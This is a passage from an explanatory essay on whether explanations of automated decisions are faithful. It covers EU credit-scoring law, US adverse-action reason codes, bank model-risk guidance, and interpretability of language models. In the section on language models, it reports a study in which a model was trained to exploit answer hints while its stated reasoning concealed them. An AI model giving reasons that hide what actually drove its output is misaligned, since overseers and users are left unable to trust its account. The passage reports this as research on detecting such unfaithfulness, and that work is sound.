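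The EU judges left it to the Vienna court to establish whether there was a contradiction. On their reading, CK can demand the profile that the firm actually produced for the phone company, because it is her personal data. She can also demand an explanation of why that profile's result differed from the one the firm gave her.

### How "equal weighting" can mislead

An explanation like the firm's can be literally true and still point to the wrong outcome. Suppose an agency adds up points for three factors and a phone company refuses anyone with fewer than 50 out of 100. These numbers are invented:

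| Factor | Points the applicant gets | Most points possible | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 12 | 15 | 80% |
| Sex | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Address | 10 | 75 | 13% |
| Total | 30 | 100 | |

The agency adds the points without multiplying any of them, so it can truthfully say it weights the three factors equally. The applicant's total is 30, and the company refuses her. But she might take "equal weighting" to mean that each factor counts for a third of the score. She would then average the three percentages, get 58 and expect the company to accept her.

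Nobody has established that this happened to CK. The example only shows that readers can't learn much from a statement about weights unless they also know how many points each factor can contribute.

### What the expert asked for

The Vienna court had to write an enforcement order precise enough to leave no doubt about what the firm had to hand over. It appointed a university professor to work this out, and the expert's report of February 2022 asked for:

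- CK's data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex.
- The mathematical formula, which has to produce her actual score when someone enters her values.
- The value that the firm gave her for each factor.
- The intervals within which different data earn the same value. For each factor, the firm would also give the lowest and highest possible values and the nearest points at which CK's value would change.
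- A list of other people's scores from the six months before and the six months after hers, calculated with the same formula.

CK could see from the range for each factor whether her address counted for far more than her date of birth, and from the nearest points of change what would have altered her score. In the invented example, if the next band of addresses earned 35 points instead of 10, the applicant would have scored 55 and got her contract.

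The comparison scores help test whether the firm is telling the truth, because it is easy to invent a formula that fits one person. An agency that wanted to hide its reliance on addresses could claim that the applicant got 14 points for date of birth, 9 for sex and 7 for address. These also add up to 30, so she could not tell that the breakdown was false. With the comparison scores, the agency's false points table would also have to give the right totals for many other people, which is unlikely.

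The expert's test requires the firm to list at least 100 people, looking further back and forward if one year doesn't provide enough. The firm must say who commissioned each score and who received it. It must then document all 100 calculations in the same way as CK's, or ask the court to choose a smaller number, at least 25. It must also explain every score that differs from what the formula predicts. If doubts remain, an expert gets access to the firm's systems.

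This is a fidelity test in which the disclosed formula is the explanation and the scores the firm sold are the model's outputs. If the court picks 25 cases at random and finds no mismatch, it can be 95% confident that the formula is wrong for fewer than about 11% of people. With 100 cases, the figure is about 3%. So 25 cases are enough to expose an invented formula, but they could easily miss a special rule for a small group. If the court chose the cases itself, it could reduce this risk by including several people who resemble CK.

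The test also has two practical difficulties. The comparison cases contain other people's personal data, and the Vienna court suggested that only a court or authority should see them. The expert also assumed that the firm could write its calculation as a simple formula, which is realistic for a points system but not for a large neural network. With a neural network, the firm could still let an expert run it on past cases to check whether it reproduces the scores and whether they change as the explanation predicts.

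### What the Court of Justice decided

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible.

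The judges reached this interpretation partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. Where the English text has "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese words relate mainly to usefulness, and the Spanish and Polish ones to importance. The German and English words can mean either that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The judges decided that these meanings complement each other, so an explanation must have enough content and be clear enough for CK to follow.

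The judges also relied on the purpose of the right, since CK can't sensibly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation therefore has to show her which of her personal data the firm used, and the firm can't refuse to give one because its calculations are complicated. However, the judges endorsed official guidelines under which a firm should find simple ways to describe its criteria and doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. This requires much less than the short, error-free description of a whole model that Rao's trilemma rules out.

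For a credit profile like CK's, the judges said that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. In the invented example, this might be: "With an address in the next band, you would have scored 55 and the company would have accepted you." (American lenders have to give their reasons for a refusal instead.)

Austrian law normally excluded access if it would endanger a trade secret. The judges held that a national law can't settle the matter in advance. A firm that believes the required information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

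The Court of Justice neither adopted nor rejected the expert's list. It left the Vienna court to decide what the firm had to give CK.

### Which kind of fidelity the law requires

The words "actually applied" require more than matching outputs. The rule summary that persuaded most of the law students matched the bail model's outputs closely but left out race and gender. That summary could hardly be called an explanation of the principles actually applied, and it would mislead a defendant about which of his data the model used. The ruling therefore seems to require internal fidelity. The judges didn't discuss surrogates, so this requirement is an inference from their wording, but it gives firms a good reason not to rely on a surrogate's fidelity score alone.

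The suggestion about different data is less strict because it concerns only how the output would change, so a firm can meet it without describing the inside of its model. The firm's statement will be correct if it changes the applicant's data and runs the real model again. A statement taken from a surrogate can be wrong in the same way as the loan summary that advised an applicant to pay down her debts when the model was counting her open accounts.

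A correct statement of this kind can also leave out a factor that affected the score. An agency could truthfully tell an applicant, "With an address in the next band, you would have scored 55," while also deducting points because she is a woman. She would learn one way to get a different result without learning about the deduction. The separate requirement that she understand which data the agency used should prevent this, as long as the agency complies honestly.

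The ruling sets no acceptable rate of error. That makes sense for a single explanation, which is either right or wrong about the person who receives it. It is less helpful to a firm that produces thousands of explanations by the same automatic method and finds that 1% of them are wrong. On the wording of the ruling, the people who received those wrong explanations were not given an explanation of the principles actually applied.

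### Concise for the reader, checkable by someone else

A short explanation is easier to read but contains less that anyone could test. CK would have to take a concise explanation, such as a sentence or two about her address, on trust. The expert's documents would let a specialist check the firm's account, but 100 documented calculations are not a concise explanation.

The Advocate General, who advises the court before the judges decide, wanted her to have both. In his opinion, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Richard de la Tour (2024) argued that the information must be complete enough for her to verify it and to confirm an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the firm's method and its result. He also wanted the firm to describe its criteria and their weighting, but he would not require it to disclose algorithms, since most people can't understand them.

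It is hard to see how CK could do this in practice. She can check whether an explanation is consistent with her refusal, which is useful because the firm's first answer appears to have failed that check. But almost any explanation that mentions a weakness in her record would pass. To establish that the weakness caused the refusal, she needs either the calculation, which Richard de la Tour would let the firm withhold, or to see how the result changes when her data changes. He accepts that the information given to her may sometimes be insufficient for verification and that giving her more could harm other people's rights.

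The judges followed much of his opinion but not this part. They cite the paragraph in which he describes a genuine right to an explanation, but not the next one, where he says the person must be able to verify it. The Vienna court had asked about this directly, and the judges replied that CK's right to check her personal data comes from another part of Article 15. They didn't say whether she must be able to check the explanation itself, and their formal answer doesn't mention verification.

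That leaves the authorities and the courts to check the firm's statement. The GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work, so they can ask for the formula even if the firm hasn't claimed a trade secret. Their staff are bound to secrecy. A court can appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did. Either could change one of CK's answers, rerun the score and see whether the statement is true. CK herself would have to move house to test a claim about her address, and she can't test one about her date of birth.

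However, the ruling doesn't require anyone to run such a test. The Vienna court had proposed that a court or authority see the secret material both to decide whether it really is a trade secret and to check that the firm's explanation is accurate. The judges asked only for a balancing of interests to decide how much CK may see. An authority could do that carefully and still pass on a false explanation if it never compared the explanation with the formula.

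The expert's test would fit well into this arrangement. The firm would write a short explanation for CK and give the full documentation to the authority. The authority would run the comparison and tell CK the result, for example that the firm's formula reproduced her score and all 100 of the others. She would learn how far she could rely on the explanation, without seeing the formula or anyone else's data. Testing every disputed score would take the authority time, but it could test each scoring method once and reuse the result in later complaints until the firm changed the method.

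### What Austrian authorities and courts did next

Two weeks after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the authority that had ordered the firm to explain itself, told the credit agencies' trade association that it would apply a high standard from then on. Explanations had to address the individual case, and a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough. Agencies that claimed a trade secret would have to disclose it to the authority, which could fine them for failing to explain or cooperate. The authority also offered to discuss a code of conduct for credit scoring. Its circular contains no method for testing whether an explanation matches the score, and a code of conduct would be a natural place for one.

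The authority has since applied these rules to another agency, KSV1870. The privacy organisation noyb brought a complaint in August 2024, and the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that KSV1870 had breached the restriction on automated decisions and had given the complainant no meaningful information about the logic involved. The complaint was also against an energy company and, like the dispute over CK's phone contract, concerned the use of scores for household services as well as for loans.

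In a case about a different complainant, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), held that people can request an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) only if a specific automated decision had legal or similarly serious effects on them. It isn't enough that a company might have relied on the score.

In that case, a mail-order company had looked up the complainant's score in April 2019. Such companies can use a score to automatically refuse payment by invoice or in instalments. A lower court ruled in November 2025 that the agency owed an explanation, because scores are generally decisive for this kind of choice. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling in June 2026 because the lower court had made no findings about any actual decision or its effects. The complainant had first asked for the information in April 2021.

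CK would easily meet this requirement, because the phone company refused her and told her why. But if an online shop doesn't offer a customer payment by invoice, she may never find out that a score was the reason. The shop and the agency hold the evidence she would need to prove it. The requirement also prevents people from using Article 15(1)(h) to ask how an agency's scoring works before they apply for anything.

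In late 2025 the EU was considering amending the GDPR through an "omnibus", a law that alters several others at once. In its *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), the authority noted that such laws usually make only technical adjustments, but this proposal goes well beyond them. It expected the Council and Parliament to negotiate for at least two to three years. Until they agree on a change, the ruling applies to the existing text.

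### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud.

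This right is broader than the GDPR's in one way, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. A loan officer who reads a score and then decides to refuse the applicant could still have to explain what the score contributed. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or phone company, not on the agency that built it. The applicant already knows whom to ask, but a phone company may know little about how the agency calculates its scores.

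The right is narrower in other ways. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so for a fully automated refusal like CK's, the GDPR will usually apply instead. The Act also covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it may not cover a points table written by hand. Article 86 doesn't contain the words "actually applied" or a method for checking the explanation. Courts may well interpret "meaningful" to require a true explanation, as the Court of Justice did for the GDPR.

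Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An omnibus law on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems on the list to 2 December 2027. It is less clear whether this also delays Article 86, because it is among the remedies in the Act's chapter on market surveillance, not in the chapter that contains those duties. A refused applicant could argue that her right already exists, and the bank could reply that the rules defining a high-risk system don't apply yet.

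Under the AI Act, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can request a system's documentation. If that isn't enough, they can ask a market surveillance authority to arrange tests of the system, which could show directly whether an explanation matches the model. The Datenschutzbehörde is already one of these national bodies in Austria, but it reported in a 2026 newsletter that the country was late in implementing the Act and had not yet chosen its market surveillance authorities.

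## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since 1976, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, has entitled refused applicants to the lender's specific reasons. Lenders usually give these reasons in a few stock phrases, such as "debts too high for income". The phrases are a very short explanation of one decision, and many lenders now have to derive them from a model that nobody can interpret directly.

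### What the lender has to state

Under the Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2021), a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons straight away or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. Lawyers call the letter informing her of any of these decisions an adverse action notice.

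The statement counts only if it contains "the specific reasons", according to the U.S. Code's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade*. Regulation B, which implements the Act, adds that these must be the principal reasons, and that it isn't enough to tell the applicant she missed the qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, fills in the details in its official comments, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*:

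- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of her car counted against her, the notice has to mention it.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help her.
- The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" will do, without adding that it was too short.

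The first two points require internal fidelity, much as the words "actually applied" seem to in the European ruling on CK's credit score. A notice that gives debts as the reason when the model used the number of open accounts breaks the rule, however well debts predict the model's decisions. But the last point lets the lender say very little. An applicant who reads "number of open accounts" can't tell whether she has too many or too few.

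She may also get two lists in one letter. If the lender used a credit score from an agency, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose up to four key factors behind that score (five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries). Those factors explain the agency's model and don't count as the lender's own reasons, which it still has to give.

### From a feature attribution to a reason code

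With a large model, a lender will typically start from a feature attribution and condense it:

1. Choose a baseline, meaning the applicants with whom to compare the refused one.
2. Calculate how much each feature raised her predicted risk relative to that baseline, for example with SHAP.
3. Drop the features that helped her.
4. Add together features that describe the same thing, such as her card balances over three, six and twelve months.
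5. Rank the results, keep the top few and replace each with a standard phrase, known as a reason code.

The fourth step alone can change which reason comes first. Suppose each of the three card-balance features raised her predicted risk by 4 percentage points, and a late payment raised it by 9. If the lender ranks the features separately, the late payment comes first. If it groups the three card-balance features, they come first with 12 points.

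### Two baselines, two sets of reasons

The baseline matters even more. Regulation B doesn't prescribe one, and the CFPB's comments describe two acceptable methods for scoring systems. Both identify the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average, which is taken either from applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or from all applicants.

Here is an invented scoring system with a pass mark of 60. The bank refuses an applicant who scores 48:

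| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 14 | 16 | 2 | 24 | **10** |
| Debt ratio | 10 | 18 | **8** | 13 | 3 |
| Length of credit history | 6 | 7 | 1 | 12 | **6** |
| Recent enquiries | 7 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Time in job | 6 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Savings | 5 | 8 | **3** | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 48 | 62 | 14 | 71 | 23 |

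If the bank states two reasons, the first method gives "debt ratio" and "savings", while the second gives two different ones, "payment record" and "length of credit history". In this example, her payment record is her biggest weakness compared with the average applicant, but it looks ordinary compared with people near the pass mark, who also tend to have mediocre payment records and make up for them with low debts.

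Both lists are exact, because the gaps in each add up to the difference between the totals. SHAP would give the same gaps with the signs reversed if it used the same baseline. A fidelity score can't settle which list is right, because both describe the real model correctly, but for different comparisons. The comments also allow any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of *either* method, which is a loose standard when the two can disagree this much.

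The bank could avoid the conflict by stating four reasons, because both methods would then pick the same four factors and the comments don't require the bank to rank them. But the applicant would learn less about which factors mattered most.

For an applicant deciding what to do next, the first baseline seems better because it compares her with people who only just passed. But she still can't tell from it which improvements would be enough. If she raised her points for debts and savings to the averages near the pass mark, she would score 59, and the bank would refuse her again. Matching the average applicant on payment record and length of history would take her to 64, but probably only after several years. To give her reliable advice, the bank would have to recalculate her score with different inputs, as the European judges suggested.

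The baseline has an even larger effect when factors interact. Suppose a model refuses only people who have both high debts and no guarantor, and our applicant has both problems. SHAP attributes the refusal entirely to her debts if the baseline is someone with low debts and no guarantor, and entirely to the missing guarantor if the baseline is someone with high debts and a guarantor. It splits the refusal equally between the two factors if the baseline is someone with low debts and a guarantor.

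The choice of explanation tool adds further variation. In a study first published in 2022, FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, worked with researchers at Stanford to test the fidelity, consistency and usability of commercial and open-source explanation tools on credit models. They found that some tools could reliably identify features that mattered to a model, but no tool was best for every model and purpose. To establish that its reason codes are accurate, a lender therefore has to test them on its own model rather than rely on the tool's reputation.

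### Can a lender validate the reasons?

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a policy statement for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law, says that lenders have the same duty to give reasons whatever technology they use. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and it can't defend itself by saying that it doesn't understand its own model.

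A lender may use a black-box model if it can produce accurate reasons for its decisions. Whether it can depends mostly on methods such as LIME and SHAP, which the CFPB addressed in an endnote. It noted that such explanations approximate the model, that lenders must still be able to validate the approximations, and that this "may not be possible with less interpretable models". The circular doesn't describe a validation test or set an acceptable error rate.

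A lender can test more than the endnote implies, though the endnote is right to be cautious. For each applicant in a sample of refusals, the lender can move the factors it named to their baseline values, rerun the real model and record how far the score improves. It then does the same with an equal number of factors chosen at random. In the example above, moving debts and savings to the averages near the pass mark adds 11 points, while moving two random factors adds 4.7 on average. The named factors are bound to raise the score more in a points system, but not when the reasons come from a local surrogate. In that case, a small difference would suggest that the named factors are the wrong ones.

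Like LIME's random variants, the altered applicants may be people who couldn't exist, and the result still depends on the baseline. So a lender can find out whether its stated reasons matter to the model, but it can't prove that they are the only correct set of principal reasons, because there may be no single correct set.

### When the wording loses the reason

A refusal letter can mislead even when the attribution behind it is accurate, if the lender describes the factor in vaguer terms. Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that a lender can't simply tick the nearest item. If nothing on the list is accurate, the lender must change the form or write in the real reason.

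For example, if a model refuses an applicant because of her profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of what it pays. The applicant would ask for a smaller loan or look for extra income, but neither would address the factor that counted against her.

Another example is a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops. The CFPB thought "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as a reason, and that the lender should give details such as the type of shop or goods. In a real case in 2008, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had restricted credit lines because customers used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

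None of the fidelity measures described so far would detect this kind of error, because they compare only numbers. Someone has to compare the phrase with the features it stands for. A bank could do this once for each reason code, which is much less work than checking each letter.

### Do the circulars still stand?

The CFPB withdrew both guidance documents on 12 May 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), and lists them in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In its entry for the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the National Consumer Law Center counts 67 withdrawn documents and points out that the CFPB doesn't dispute the content of any of them in the notice.

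The Bureau gave general reasons for the withdrawal. It now wants to issue guidance only when this is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and it is limiting its enforcement to what statutes require. It also argued that nobody should have relied on the guidance, because it was never binding. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it might reissue some documents after a review. The Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress on new rules, noted in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) that the Bureau had not analysed the costs and benefits or asked for public comments.

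The notice did not replace the circulars, but most of their content has another legal basis. The Act still requires specific reasons, and the official comments to Regulation B contain the words about factors "actually considered or scored". The rule against ticking the nearest item comes from the regulation's appendix. The notice did remove the CFPB's application of these rules to complex models, including the endnote about validating approximations. A lender that sends inaccurate reasons still breaks the law, though the CFPB is now less likely to pursue it. Other federal agencies and state attorneys general can also enforce the rules.

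The Bureau has since amended Regulation B itself. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the main changes concern discrimination, statements that discourage people from applying, and special lending programmes, rather than the duty to give reasons.

A separate 2023 rule, which lenders challenged in court, would have required them to report their reasons for refusing credit to small businesses. The May 2026 version dropped that requirement, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. With the data, a supervisor could have noticed when a lender gave the same two reasons to nearly every applicant it refused, an easily checked sign of careless reason codes.

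### A summary aimed at the harm

A supervisor, unlike the applicant, wants to know whether the model as a whole does something harmful, and she may have time for only a simple summary of it. Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess argue in *Unpacking the Black Box* that she generally does better with a summary aimed at the harm she is worried about than with the natural choice, the summary with the highest fidelity.

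A small example shows why. Suppose a model's risk score is

$$B = 3z_1 + z_2$$

where $z_1$ measures missed payments and $z_2$ measures how often the applicant has moved house. The two are uncorrelated and have the same spread. The supervisor can see a summary with only one feature:

| Summary | $R^2$ | Difference between groups that it shows |
|---|---|---|
| $3z_1$ | 0.90 | 0 |
| $z_2$ | 0.10 | 1 |

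Suppose two ethnic groups miss payments equally often, but one moves more, so its average $z_2$ is 1 higher. The model's average score is then 1 point higher for that group. The first summary captures 90% of the variation in the score but none of the difference between the groups. The second summary describes the model poorly overall but captures the whole difference.

The lender's incentives make this worse. If the lender knows that the supervisor will see only the summary with the best overall fit, it can use $z_2$ however it likes, provided missed payments remain the larger influence. It loses that freedom when the summary is aimed at the difference between groups. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess also applied the argument to consumer lending and found that complex models checked with targeted tools did better than simple transparent ones, for both the lender and the regulator. This seriously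 challenges Rudin's preference for readable models, at least where a competent regulator does the checking.

The argument depends on the supervisor knowing which harm to look for. If she asks only about ethnic groups, she won't notice that the model also penalises people for having children. A general summary or a readable model might show her something she hadn't thought of. She also needs to know, or have a good estimate of, which group each applicant belongs to. Her summary would be no use to the refused applicant, who might have been refused for reasons unrelated to $z_2$.

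The law also affects what the supervisor should look for. Until 2026, Regulation B referred to an "effects test", under which a neutral factor could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. The National Law Review reports that the amended regulation rejects this test. Under the new official comment, a neutral factor is a problem only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. In the example, the 1-point difference would no longer be enough. A targeted summary would show the supervisor where to look, but she would need evidence from outside the model, such as emails or design documents, to show why the lender included house moves.

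In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### What bank supervisors ask for

Besides fairness to applicants, bank supervisors have a financial reason to care about explanations, because a bank that misunderstands its own models can lose a lot of money. Three US agencies supervise how banks manage this risk: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026 they replaced their main guidance, issued in 2011, with the document accompanying the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion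 in assets. They also withdrew older guidance, including the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes.

The new guidance covers credit models that use machine learning, but not generative AI or AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The guidance isn't binding, so it can't require a bank to measure the fidelity of its explanations or publish the result. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC's statement that the guidance contains no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements" and that examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

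*Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, isn't binding either. In it, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) present their own views, not the bank's. They define explainability as the extent to which a human can be given an explanation of a model's output. Taken literally, that definition doesn't require the explanation to be true, so a supervisor who adopted it would need a separate test of fidelity.

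Their main proposal is to ask for more explanation where more is at stake. An internal chatbot would need less explanation than a system that directly affects customers. The Swiss banking law centre CDBF summarises the reasoning as a concern that strict explainability rules effectively keep the most advanced models out of banks, which may lose better ways of managing risk. The proposal is sensible, and credit decisions clearly need more explanation than most uses. But asking for more explanation doesn't make the explanation more accurate. A bank could respond with longer letters and more charts, all based on the same inaccurate surrogate model.

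American supervisors may yet ask for something more specific. KPMG reports that the three agencies plan to request information about AI models, and PYMNTS reports that the OCC is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. In the meantime, KPMG notes, examiners can still act when poor risk management leads to a violation of law. Giving inaccurate reasons for refusing credit is such a violation, so an examiner could reasonably ask a bank how it knows that its reason codes match its model.

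## Stand-in models for large language models

People who study a commercial language model usually can't insist on seeing it, as a bank examiner can with a credit model, because the company lets them send and receive text but doesn't release the model's parameters. They could ask the model for its reasons, but its written reasoning is also an explanation that may not match its computation. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar deliberately trained a small model to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while giving other reasons for its answers. The model got 98% of the questions right with the hints and 38% without them, but its stated reasons never mentioned the hints.

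Researchers often study a stand-in for a large language model. Outsiders can examine an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, and hope the findings carry over to a closed one. Researchers with access to a model's internals can build a replacement model, which swaps parts of the original for parts that are easier to read.

### An open model in place of a closed one

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested how far findings from open models might carry over to closed ones. They compared eleven models from four families. The Llama and Qwen models are open, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are closed. The team calls the open model a surrogate, but nobody fitted it to the closed model's outputs, so there is less reason to expect a match than with the bank's three-line summary.

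The main test used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. For each prompt $x$, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the positive and negative answers:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(+) - \log P(-)$$

This quantity, the log-odds, is 0 when the two answers are equally likely and 3 when the positive answer is about 20 times as likely. The researchers then removed one sentence $i$ at a time and recorded the change, which they call the sentence's attribution:

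$$\Delta\ell(x, i) = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without } i)$$

Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation ($r^2$) between two models' log-odds, and attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between their attributions. Two models can give the same answer with the same confidence but have different attributions. For example, both might have log-odds of 3 on a question about whether an applicant may appeal. If removing the sentence "Applicants may appeal within 30 days" lowers the log-odds to 0.5 in one model and only to 2.8 in the other, the sentence has an attribution of 2.5 in the first model and 0.2 in the second.

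Over all pairs of models, the median was 0.72 for prediction fidelity and 0.45 for attribution fidelity. For pairs of one open and one closed model, which matter most to an outsider, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40. Measurement noise explains little of the shortfall in attribution fidelity, because repeated measurements gave a ceiling of at least 0.91. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, median attribution fidelity fell to 0.17. These scores can overstate agreement, because correlation ignores differences in scale.

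Part of the gap between the models' agreement on answers and their agreement on reasons comes from pooling the prompts. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, prediction fidelity was 0.66 over all prompts, but only 0.42 and 0.35 when prompts with each true answer were analyzed separately. To see how pooling can raise fidelity, suppose that half the questions have a positive answer, and that two models' log-odds average +2 on those and −2 on the rest, varying independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. Within each half, $r^2$ is 0. Over all the questions, the correlation is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so $r^2$ is 0.64, just because both models can usually tell the two kinds of question apart.

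The medians over all pairs show the same pattern:

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| True answer positive | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| True answer negative | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| True answer positive, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| True answer negative, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Attribution fidelity hardly changes when the researchers split the prompts by true answer, because subtracting one log-odds value from another cancels a model's general lean towards yes or no. The models seem to agree moderately on both reasons and answers, and 0.72 probably overstates how similar their predictions are. The last two rows don't prove that models agree on reasons more than on answers, because keeping only the prompts that both models got right narrows the range of log-odds, which alone tends to lower $r^2$.

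### Attention looks alike and explains little

Researchers with access to a model's internals often look at its attention weights, which determine how much information it draws from each earlier part of the text. Average attention agreed closely among the open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90. But one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. Part of this mismatch may come from the formula, because attention weights are never negative but attributions can be. Even so, similar attention patterns are poor evidence that two models depend on the same sentences.

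Chlenski and colleagues found something similar when they measured how far removing a sentence moved a model's internal state. Agreement between models was high for the size of the movement (0.84) but low for how closely it lined up with the direction that separates the two answers (0.20).

An open model can still be a useful guide for some prompts. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen's top sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time. Choosing at random would have given 29%, and counting shared words gave 63%. On the other prompts, the two models' top sentences matched only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify the prompts where it was a good guide.

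The study covers only classification tasks, where a model picks from a few fixed answers, but most people use language models to write longer text. It also leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their owners don't reveal probabilities. An outsider could estimate these by asking each question many times, but that would be expensive and would miss small changes.

Even with more data, outsiders can measure attribution fidelity only if they have the closed model's own attributions, in which case they don't need an open model to supply them. The open model would be most useful for studying internal steps, but outsiders can't observe those steps in the closed model, so they can't check whether the open model's steps match.

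### How to build a replacement model

A company can inspect the numbers inside its own language model, but they are hard to interpret. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a block of artificial neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

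Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method that Anthropic developed to get around this:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record what goes into and comes out of each MLP.
2. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the MLPs' outputs. It does this with features, which are units that ideally each respond to one recognizable thing, such as the word "digital". A feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output there and at every later layer. The training penalizes having many features active at once.
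3. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs and leave the attention parts as they were.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a current Anthropic model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. It reconstructed the MLP outputs with a normalized error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for a small 18-layer research model.

Even with that smaller error, the research model's replacement predicted the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out easy tokens probably lowered the figure, while leaving out the original's mistakes may have raised it. The match can be far better on narrower inputs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched it on 98.7% of tokens in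 prompts for a few specific memory tasks. As with the bank's 93%, interpreting either figure requires knowing which inputs were tested.

### What the error terms hold

Since a 50% match isn't good enough for explaining a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original, along with the factors that rescale each layer's state. Then, at every layer and token, they add an error term:

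$$e = y - \hat{y}$$

Here $y$ is the original MLP's output and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's reconstruction of it. Since $\hat{y} + e = y$, the corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains that the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder misses.

The perfect match is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything. If the transcoder's output $\hat{y}$ were always zero, the error term would be the whole MLP output, and the match would still be perfect. Similarly, the bank's loan summary would match every decision if it had a fourth line telling applicants to reverse the answer whenever the rules got it wrong.

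A better question is how much of the output depends on the errors. The researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram in which arrows run from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the output. Each arrow has a number for the strength of its effect. The error terms appear in the graph too, but no arrows lead into them, so a reader can't trace where they came from. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the two usual scores:

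- The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from something other than an error, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.
- The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through any error.

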